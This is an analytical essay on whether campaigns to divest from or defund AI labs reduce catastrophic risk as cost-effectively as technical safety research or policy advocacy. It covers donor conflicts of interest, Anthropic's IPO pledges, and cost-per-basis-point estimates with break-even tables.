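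The commenter worried mainly about conflicts of interest. Donors who own AI shares may persuade themselves that dangerous AI is still far away, or that a pause is impossible, because a pause would cost them money. Todd also worried about bias, and that safety advocates would lose credibility if they profited from the companies they warn about.

Another participant suggested holding the shares in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor gives up the money but recommends how to spend it. The donor could then no longer keep the profits. The critic replied that donors would still want the account to grow, because anyone who earns money to give it away would like to give away a billion dollars. The critic is right that this arrangement removes only the personal motive, since a donor who hopes to do a lot of good with AI profits still has a reason to oppose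 a law that would shrink them.

The other participant asked how the harm from this bias would compare with the good done by the extra donations, and noted that Nvidia's shares had tripled in a year. Todd similarly argued that if AI companies grew from 5 per cent of the stock index to more than half, their shares would beat the index at least tenfold, and someone who held only other shares would miss 95 per cent of the possible gains. He felt uneasy about owning AI shares but doubted that the drawbacks could make each dollar only a tenth as useful.

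The possible gain from holding AI shares is smaller today. If AI companies and their suppliers already make up nearly 30 per cent of the index, their shares can beat it by little more than threefold, even if every other company becomes worthless. If the shares return 3 percentage points a year more than the index, a donor who reinvests the profits has about a third more money after ten years. Owning the shares would cancel that gain if it led the donor to choose projects that do a quarter less good per dollar.

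The participants also disagreed about whether to avoid ordinary index funds. The critic thought this went too far, because such funds simply follow the market. The other participant replied that investing in the S&P 500 was far from a neutral position on AI, and listed alternatives such as funds of smaller companies or funds that hold equal amounts of each company.

Another commenter reversed the argument for mission hedging. Donors who are very pessimistic about alignment might think that safety work can succeed only if something, such as a crash, delays AI. They should then own assets that do well when AI shares fall, so they have money to spend during the delay. This follows if a dollar does more good when progress is slow.

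People who influence policy have a sharper conflict of interest. When Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, planned to work on AI safety standards, he disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president and had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. A commenter guessed that he was among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, partly because they carried important voting rights. That reason has been weaker since the listing, because the founders' jointly owned share keeps them in control even if they sell the rest.

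Critics have also questioned whether employees who judge the safety of Anthropic's models should accept shares, since finding a model unsafe could cost them a fortune. Anthropic could pay these employees the same amount in cash instead. If it withheld the shares without replacing them, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable.

### When the money arrives, and how much is left

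Anthropic's listing made the possible donations much larger. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about 14 times the $8 billion or so that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed to all its causes since 2014. But the founders can withdraw their promises, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

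UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of other gifts. Employees may have pledged shares worth $23 billion, and the company could add $53 billion by matching longer-serving employees' donations three to one and newer employees' donations one to one. A new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund received 5 per cent of the company, worth about $80 billion. These figures assume a share price of about $95. Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety, and the fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

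The founders' pledges also grew quickly in value, from about $38 billion at February's valuation, by Transformer's estimate, to three times that at the listing. A founder who had sold everything in February to avoid a conflict of interest would have had far less to give in November.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. Like a donor-advised fund, this prevents personal gain, but the non-profit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

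Most employees cannot spend their new wealth on safety yet. They could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first trading day, but many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. If AI agents become able to take over the internet as early as Amodei warned in September, that will happen at about the time the shares become available, and charities will then need months more to hire. The founders can sell some shares sooner. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut, The Straits Times reported. That is a little over 1 per cent of a founder's stake.

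A fall in the share price can also shrink these gifts before anyone makes them. At $82.78 a share instead of $95, the $156 billion becomes about $136 billion. The value of the Public Benefit Fund's holding can change proportionally more than the share price, because the fund receives another 2 per cent of the company if the price reaches about $124.50, 50 per cent above the listing price. Its holding would then be worth about $148 billion, compared with $71 billion at $83.

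Todd warned in 2024 of a much larger fall. Nvidia had lost 60 per cent of its value in 2022, and he estimated a 15 per cent chance that it would halve within a year. He based this on the prices of options, which investors use to bet on or insure against price changes. A commenter using a different measure from the options market got about 5 per cent. Todd expected other shares and cryptocurrencies to fall at the same time, so even donors who had sold their AI shares might lose money.

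He also thought a crash could make AI safety advocates look like alarmists and make it harder for them to get laws passed. A halving of AI share prices might delay transformative AI by a couple of years, which would make the lost donations less urgent. But higher interest rates could cause a crash without slowing AI much, and safety groups would then lose money while they still needed it.

This gives donors with no connection to Anthropic a reason to sell AI shares apart from depriving the labs of capital. If they keep the shares, they will have most to give when Anthropic's founders and staff are also rich, and least when safety groups are short of money. A donor with safer investments could keep a research group open after a crash, when its other supporters had stopped giving. Dickens's model doesn't include this benefit, because in it the value of a donation depends on AI progress, not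 on what other donors give.

### Rules at safety organisations

Some safety organisations have published rules about financial interests, but these rules do not require staff to sell AI shares. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from the companies whose models it tests, though it accepts payment for the testing.

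Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. The published summary does not name the companies or mention AI shares. Staff who investigate grants must disclose financial interests that could affect their work, and may have to leave a decision to someone else. A ban on trading doesn't remove the conflict for people who already own the shares, and might stop them from selling. The rules on personal investments exempt index funds, although $500,000 in an S&P 500 fund includes nearly $150,000 in AI companies and their suppliers.

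METR takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses their models free of charge. It also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. Anthropic's staff therefore cannot fund METR, however rich they become, and it has to rely on other donors.

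## Comparing the strategy with technical research and governance work

A donor with $1 million to spend on AI risk could pay organisers to persuade investors to avoid frontier labs, or could fund direct safety work. People in effective altruism often begin such a choice with scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve a problem, neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it, and tractability is how far extra resources would help. One way to combine them is

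good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar).

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra $1 million raises spending by 1 per cent in a field with $100 million a year, but by only 0.1 per cent in a field with $1 billion. If the two fields are equal in scale and tractability, the money does ten times as much good in the smaller one.

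Investor campaigns and safety research both aim to prevent an AI catastrophe, so the scale of the problem doesn't favour either. Campaigns seem more neglected, because few people run them. *Financing Our Final Hour*, a book chapter on investor campaigns, points out that many global risks have yet to attract one. Neglect is an advantage mainly because a field's easiest opportunities are still open. In this field even those may be poor, because the first campaigner against AI investment faces as many willing replacement investors as the hundredth would.

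To take the comparison further, donors need a rough expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of each possible result by its probability. A convenient unit is the cost of lowering the probability of catastrophe by one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

### What direct safety work costs

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) estimates that reducing existential risk by one basis point through technical safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. NunoSempere, a forecaster, wrote the piece for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before posting it in July 2026.

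The estimate treats the whole field as one project:

cost per basis point = researchers × yearly cost of each × years worked ÷ basis points of risk removed.

NunoSempere assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 each per year, and had together reduced risk by 1 to 200 basis points. Nobody has measured the reduction in risk, and its range is proportionally the widest of these estimates. NunoSempere capped it at 200 basis points (2 per cent) because 5 per cent seemed clearly too high. SoGive's editors suspected that the field might be smaller and have achieved more, but also that each person might cost more.

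The result is an average for the whole field. A donor's next dollar will probably do less, since the best projects tend to get funded first. NunoSempere thinks some programmes, such as the MATS training programme, can still match the average.

As a check, NunoSempere also worked out two limits. If safety donors had $3–15 billion and spent all of it to eliminate all existential risk, which the forecaster put at 7 to 30 per cent, they would pay about $5.4 million per basis point. A project that costs less than this per basis point is excellent. At the other extreme, a project employing 10 to 100 million people for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe would cost about $3 billion per basis point. NunoSempere would reject anything more expensive.

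These prices are far below what a basis point is worth. The US government values a life at about $10 million when it writes safety rules. The economist Charles Jones, in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), infers that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. For 340 million Americans, that makes a basis point worth $340 billion. Even a very inefficient boycott would be worth its cost by that standard, but a donor can spend each dollar only once, so the price of the alternatives matters more. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones, which might be worth $6,000 to someone who can get an excellent pair for under $500.

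Published conversions of this kind need checking. NunoSempere cites default figures from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as $1.6–4 million per basis point, but the same passage gives them as a 0.6 per cent reduction in risk for $8–20 billion, which is $133–333 million per basis point.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a student's career calculator, provides another way to estimate the cost of reducing AI risk through research. It assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5 per cent of its current level, a figure taken from a forum comment. It also estimates that the field has accumulated about 15,000 researcher-years, so one more would cut the risk by about 1/200,000 of its current level. If the risk is 10 per cent and a researcher-year costs $150,000, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs about $31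 million.

That is close to NunoSempere's median, but both figures depend on a guess about how much research helps, so their agreement is weak support. The student also wrongly attributed the calculator's 0.75 per cent risk of catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate was 25 per cent. Using Samotsvety's estimate lowers the cost of reducing risk by a basis point from about $420 million to about $12 million. After a member of the group pointed out the error, the student stood by the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

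### Estimates in other units

Some evaluators count something easier to observe than the risk of catastrophe, such as research output. In an early attempt, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, estimated how much research several training programmes and events would produce, some of which it ran itself. Its unit was a year of work by a research scientist of standard ability on making AI systems harder to fool. Work by students or on less relevant topics counted for less, and research lost 20 per cent of its value for each year it was delayed.

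The results varied by a factor of about 6,000. The Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for students, produced 4.7 research years per $1 million. A social event at an AI conference cost $5,200 and produced 150 research years, or 29,000 per $1 million. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one of the reports on these models, says that most of its assumptions were second-hand and followed "a short moment of thought".

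The conference result is weak evidence, as converting it into risk shows. At $100,000 a year, NunoSempere's $27 million pays for 270 years of research. If those years are worth as much as the Center's, a $5,200 party would have lowered the probability of human extinction by half a basis point. Work by politicians or lobbyists also has no value in this unit, so it cannot measure an investor campaign.

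Videos are easier to count. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, borrowed their model from GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by cost-effectiveness. For each YouTube channel about AI safety, they calculated

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × clarity × message,

and divided by the cost, including the creators' unpaid time. The last three factors are judgements. An influential audience scores more than a random one, and a message the evaluator opposes counts as negative. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24, after an allowance for its mostly American audience.

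One creator replied that his score should be 389 instead of 18. He said Abramovitch and Chen had counted 12 weeks of work instead of four and had underestimated his audience's viewing time by a factor of ten. Abramovitch accepted that some data might be wrong but defended the cost estimate because unpaid weeks were still work. The creator also noticed that the 17 million views credited to one podcast belonged to its whole channel, which included popular films about killer drones and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about a million views.

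At 200 minutes per dollar, $27 million buys 90 million hours of viewing. Videos would match technical research if that much viewing lowered the risk by one in 10,000. An effect that large is believable, but nobody has tested it.

The published case for policy work relies mostly on the claim that it is neglected. Rethink Priorities commissioned Dickens to look for neglected projects, and his top recommendations included talking to policymakers about extinction risk and drafting AI laws. Research on safety or policy helps only if governments and companies adopt it, yet quick estimates put spending on getting it adopted at less than a tenth of spending on research. One count of LinkedIn profiles found three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Dickens spent three months on the report, had no background in policy and gave some large topics only an hour.

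In an earlier rough model, he had estimated that policy work was about three times as valuable per dollar as technical research. More pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while it fell below one if researchers had about an even chance of solving alignment without government help. He called the numbers made up, and he had decided to give to policy before he built the model. Still, the range shows how much the choice depends on whether alignment research is close to success. If research needs $100 billion and will get $1 billion, another $1 million is very unlikely to determine whether it succeeds.

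Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for a campaign to cut investment in AI labs. Animal Charity Evaluators studied divestment campaigns in general but could not find out what any of them had cost the campaigners. The effects of divestment were also hard to isolate, because there had been few campaigns and most ran alongside other kinds of protest. In the LessWrong dispute of August 2026, the participant who thought divestment too weak to matter had not made an estimate either, but was willing to be persuaded by one.

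### A simple divestment campaign

Suppose organisers spend $1 million and persuade investors to sell $100 million of shares in AI companies. If other investors replace 99 per cent of the money, the middle estimate for existing shares, the companies lose $1 million. That is 0.00014 per cent of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies were planning to spend in 2026. If compute grows fivefold a year, the delay formula gives

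$1 million ÷ $725 billion ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.00000086 years, or about 27 seconds.

If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the delay is 47 seconds.

The middle estimate is that each month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. At that rate, the 27 seconds of delay bought with $1 million lower it by about one in 100 million, which works out to $9.7 billion per basis point. Technical research costs $27 million per basis point, so the same $1 million reduces the probability 360 times as much.

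Even if no other investor replaced any of the money, so that the companies lost the full $100 million, the cost would fall only to $97 million per basis point, still more than three times that of research. If the same $1 million loss fell entirely on Anthropic, it would delay that lab by about seven minutes, longer than it would delay the whole industry, because Anthropic's budget is much smaller. But delaying one lab may not delay the frontier, and it may help a less careful rival.

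### A new lab, a group of banks and a law

Refusing to fund a new lab looks much better. Suppose a $1 million effort persuades several wealthy people who worry about AI to withhold $100 million from a lab that would otherwise have $200 million for the year. If other funders replace 75 per cent of that, the lab loses $25 million, an eighth of its budget, and falls about 30 days behind.

Most new labs never lead the field, so their delays rarely affect anyone else. If this lab has a 2 per cent chance of one day leading by at least a month, and would still be 30 days late by then, the expected delay at the frontier is about 15 hours. If each month of delay at the frontier lowers the risk by ten basis points, this delay lowers it by 0.2 basis points, at a cost of $5 million per basis point.

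The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that delaying this lab lowers risk at all. A better starting assumption is that delaying a single lab has no effect on risk, which would make the campaign worthless. If the lab is more careful than its rivals and a month's delay raises risk by 0.1 points, the campaign raises risk by about as much as $5 million of research lowers it.

The investors may also have planned to donate their profits. The refusal is worth about 0.16 basis points more than spending the $1 million on research, but losing $4.4 million of future research donations would cancel that advantage. An extra return of 4.4 per cent on the $100 million would produce that much, and early investors in Anthropic earned far more. For investors like Tallinn, the lost donations could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

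The cost-effectiveness of a lender boycott depends on its scale. Suppose each $1 million of campaigning persuades large banks to refuse $1 billion of loans to the smaller cloud companies that build data centres. If other lenders replace 75 per cent of that money, the companies end up with $250 million less. Relative to the industry's spending, this would delay AI by almost two hours and lower risk by 0.026 basis points, at a cost of $39 million per basis point. Research is slightly better, at $27 million per basis point.

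That favors the boycott, because losing a loan costs a company less than losing the same amount in share sales. The ratio of $1,000 refused for each dollar spent on campaigning is also a guess. Green and Vallee showed that strict bank policies hurt coal companies but did not count what environmental groups spent to get those policies adopted.

Finally, a campaign might help to pass a law, such as the one discussed earlier that would slow every American lab by six months. If $1 million of campaigning raises the chance that this law passes by one in 1,000, it reduces risk by 0.06 basis points, at a cost of about $17 million per basis point. This is cheaper than technical research, although almost none of the effect comes from taking money away from a lab.

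| Use of $1 million | Expected delay | Fall in risk, basis points | Cost per basis point | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to sell existing shares | 27 seconds | 0.0001 | $9.7 billion | Money moved per campaign dollar |
| Refusal to fund a new lab | 15 hours | 0.2 | $5 million, before lost donations | Whether delaying that lab lowers risk |
| Bank boycott of smaller cloud companies | 1.9 hours | 0.026 | $39 million | Loans refused per campaign dollar |
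| Campaign that may help pass a law | 4.4 hours | 0.06 | $17 million | Change in the chance of a law |
| Technical safety research, median estimate | None | 0.037 | $27 million | How much research lowers risk |

### Break-even values

A break-even value is how large an uncertain factor must be for a campaign to do as much good as a direct project. The calculations below keep every other assumption from the cases above and compare each campaign with $1 million of technical research, at the bottom, median and top of NunoSempere's range of prices.

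| Case and uncertain factor | Research costs $1.8 million per basis point | $27 million | $1.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sales: money moved by $1 million of campaigning | $540 billion | $36 billion | $780 million |
| New lab: fall in risk per month of delay | 0.28 points | 0.019 points | 0.0004 points |
| Bank boycott: loans refused per $1 million of campaigning | $22 billion | $1.4 billion | $31 million |
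| Law: increase in its chance | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 75,000 |

Even in the most favourable column, investors would have to sell $780 million in shares for every $1 million spent on campaigning. The whole tobacco campaign led to about $5 billion in share sales over three decades. To match the median estimate for research, a $1 million campaign would have to bring about seven times that amount.

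The threshold for a new lab is low enough that someone who is fairly sure the lab would be reckless should want investors to refuse to fund it. The threshold leaves out lost profits, so it applies best to people who would not have donated them. The low threshold doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the lab would be more careful than its rivals, because the true value of withholding funding may be negative.

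For banks, the organisers could consider the cost of getting one bank to adopt a policy. If persuading a large bank costs $5 million, the bank would have to refuse about $7 billion of loans that would otherwise have gone to smaller cloud companies. The calculation also assumes that most other large banks would refuse these loans.

Divestment as a way to get the law passed should be compared with policy advocacy, because a donor who wants a law can pay people to draft it and explain it to legislators. If policy advocacy is three times as cost-effective as research, as in Dickens's earlier model, it costs $9 million per basis point. A divestment campaign would then have to raise the chance of the law by one in 540 to be as good. Campaigners might reach students and churchgoers who would never read a bill, but they ask a pension fund to sell shares in the hope that legislators will respond,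 while lobbyists can ask legislators directly.

### Whether either kind of work helps

Reducing investment in AI labs and doing safety research can both make catastrophe more likely. Slowing a careful lab may help a reckless one, and safety research may speed up AI. *When is AI safety research harmful?* explains that research which makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, so companies release it sooner. If the remaining dangers are hard to detect, they may release a system that only seems safe. According to the post, theoretical research is less likely to happen without donors, so funding it has a larger effect, good or bad.

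NunoSempere's estimate counts only the benefits of research, though the forecaster acknowledges that safety advocates may have done harm by telling ambitious people how powerful AI could become, and notes that people from the rationality community, which overlaps with effective altruism, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Commenters on the student's calculator raised the same problem. The student suggested in reply giving research a 90 per cent chance of lowering risk and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by as much, which would reduce its expected value by a fifth. One commenter thought it more important that anyone starting a career in safety first explain why earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid doing the same.

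A one-fifth reduction would hardly affect the comparison with share sales, where research is ahead by a factor of 360. It would bring research nearly level with the bank boycott, with research costing $34 million per basis point and the boycott $39 million. If research is as likely to do harm as good, its expected value is zero, and even 27 seconds of helpful delay is better. Donors who believe that should still consider whether advocacy for a law would be better than either.

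### Very small probabilities

The share-sale campaign lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100 million. Some people will not act on numbers that small, and they have a point here. A one-month delay might let a government finish a treaty or a researcher find a dangerous flaw, but a 27-second delay will almost always change nothing. The calculation assumes that the rare occasions when the delay does matter make up for all the times it doesn't.

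NunoSempere treats a cost above $3 billion per basis point as a warning that a project is grossly inefficient or resembles Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment, and a tiny chance that the promise is true seems to justify paying. The share-sale campaign costs $9.7 billion per basis point, more than three times that threshold.

Spending $1 million on research also lowers the risk only slightly, by about one in 270,000 on the median estimate. But a research group can show a donor its experiments, and an advocate can show which legislators changed a bill. A campaigner who delayed AI by half a minute could show only the shares that investors sold, which are a poor measure of how much the labs lost.

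### Relations with the labs

Many safety researchers need access to the labs' models and computing power, and might lose it if the labs came to see the whole safety community as hostile. Suppose a campaign has a 10 per cent chance of making a lab cut off a group that spends $10 million a year, which would make the group half as useful for a year. The expected loss is $500,000 of research, or half the campaign's budget. Organisers with no ties to safety researchers would pose less of this risk.

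Some pause advocates consider this dependence a problem in itself. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, about a gathering of the campaign group PauseAI, reported a view that technical safety work either advances AI while being called safety or relies so heavily on the labs that they can influence it. People who hold that view would see little harm in researchers losing access to the labs, and might think it would make them more independent.

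### Whether staff and donors can switch

The calculations above assume that money and workers can move freely between campaigns and research, but a good machine-learning researcher may be a poor organiser, and vice versa. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, estimates in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that technical safety researchers at some employers can start on about $1 million a year, including shares. Public campaigners earn much less and get more abuse. MacAskill expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose AI shares have risen, and thinks workers are scarcer than money for now.

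Much of the new money comes from Anthropic, whose staff are unlikely to fund a boycott of their own company. PauseAI, by contrast, was short of funds. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked how PauseAI would tell its volunteers that its money would last only until October.

If new donors fund all the best research, the next dollar given to research will do less good. If the cost of research rose tenfold, to $270 million per basis point, a campaign would need to raise the chance of a law by only one in 16,000 to compete, or persuade banks to refuse about $144 million of loans per $1 million spent. However, policy advocates who cannot take money from lab employees would still be short of funds, and a donor with no ties to the labs might do more good by supporting them.

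A student volunteer who spends an evening a week asking a university to sell its AI shares probably would not have spent it on alignment research. The campaign takes time from the student's other activities, which might include writing to a member of Congress. A safety organisation gives up far more when it moves a paid policy expert onto the same campaign.

### Where funders, pause advocates and sceptics disagree

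Large funders disagree with pause advocates mainly about how much technical research can achieve. According to Dickens, philanthropic funders put a lot of money into this research and less into policy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, looks for opportunities in research, training and policy in several countries. A member of its staff wrote in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025) that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. An investor campaign seeking such a funder's support would have to supply figures for how much money is moved and how much is replaced, which no published estimate provides.

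PauseAI wants an international treaty, so its supporters' case depends mainly on the benefit of delay and the chance of a law. Someone who puts the benefit at 0.5 percentage points a month, the top of the range, needs to raise the chance of the six-month law by only one in 8,100 to match median research. A treaty that also bound China would remove the main reason to expect harm from delay. But even at 0.5 points a month, research does about 70 times as much good as the share-sale campaign. People who strongly believe in pausing AI therefore have a better reason to seek laws and treaties than to ask people to sell their shares.

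Dickens shares the pause advocates' goal, since he considers a moratorium on frontier AI the best way to prevent extinction. He accepts that advocacy can backfire, but thinks peaceful protest usually gains support. He thinks past harm came from telling people that AI would be important rather than dangerous. He recommends working on policy directly. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a 20-hour attempt to evaluate safety charities, puts pause advocates in the same category as groups that test models, because both try to stop unsafe AI from going ahead. A divestment campaign would compete with both for donors who favour stopping unsafe AI in this way.

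MacAskill would move people towards problems he thinks both sides neglect, such as small groups using AI to seize power, or the moral status of AI systems. He thinks people who go into these areas are generally more valuable than additional technical or governance staff. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that some people now in technical or policy jobs could do more good by bringing others into the field. On either view, a divestment campaign has to meet a higher standard, because the best alternative may do more good than the research in the tables.

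Sceptics of divestment often agree that AI is dangerous, and may even support a pause. They disagree with supporters of divestment about how much money a campaign can keep from the labs and what investors give up by selling. One participant in the August dispute thought a safety-minded investor could keep the shares and use the profits to buy computing power just before AI began to improve itself rapidly. If that computing power went to safety research at the most important moment, investors who had sold their shares would have given up a great deal.

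The calculation leaves out a moral objection that some people consider decisive. A commenter on *Ethical AI investments?* thought the consequences gave little reason to sell AI shares, but still thought it wrong to profit from actions that might destroy humanity. People who agree can sell their own shares with little harm to anyone else. A better estimate of the replacement share would not change their minds, and their reason for selling doesn't require a safety organisation to spend $1 million persuading others.
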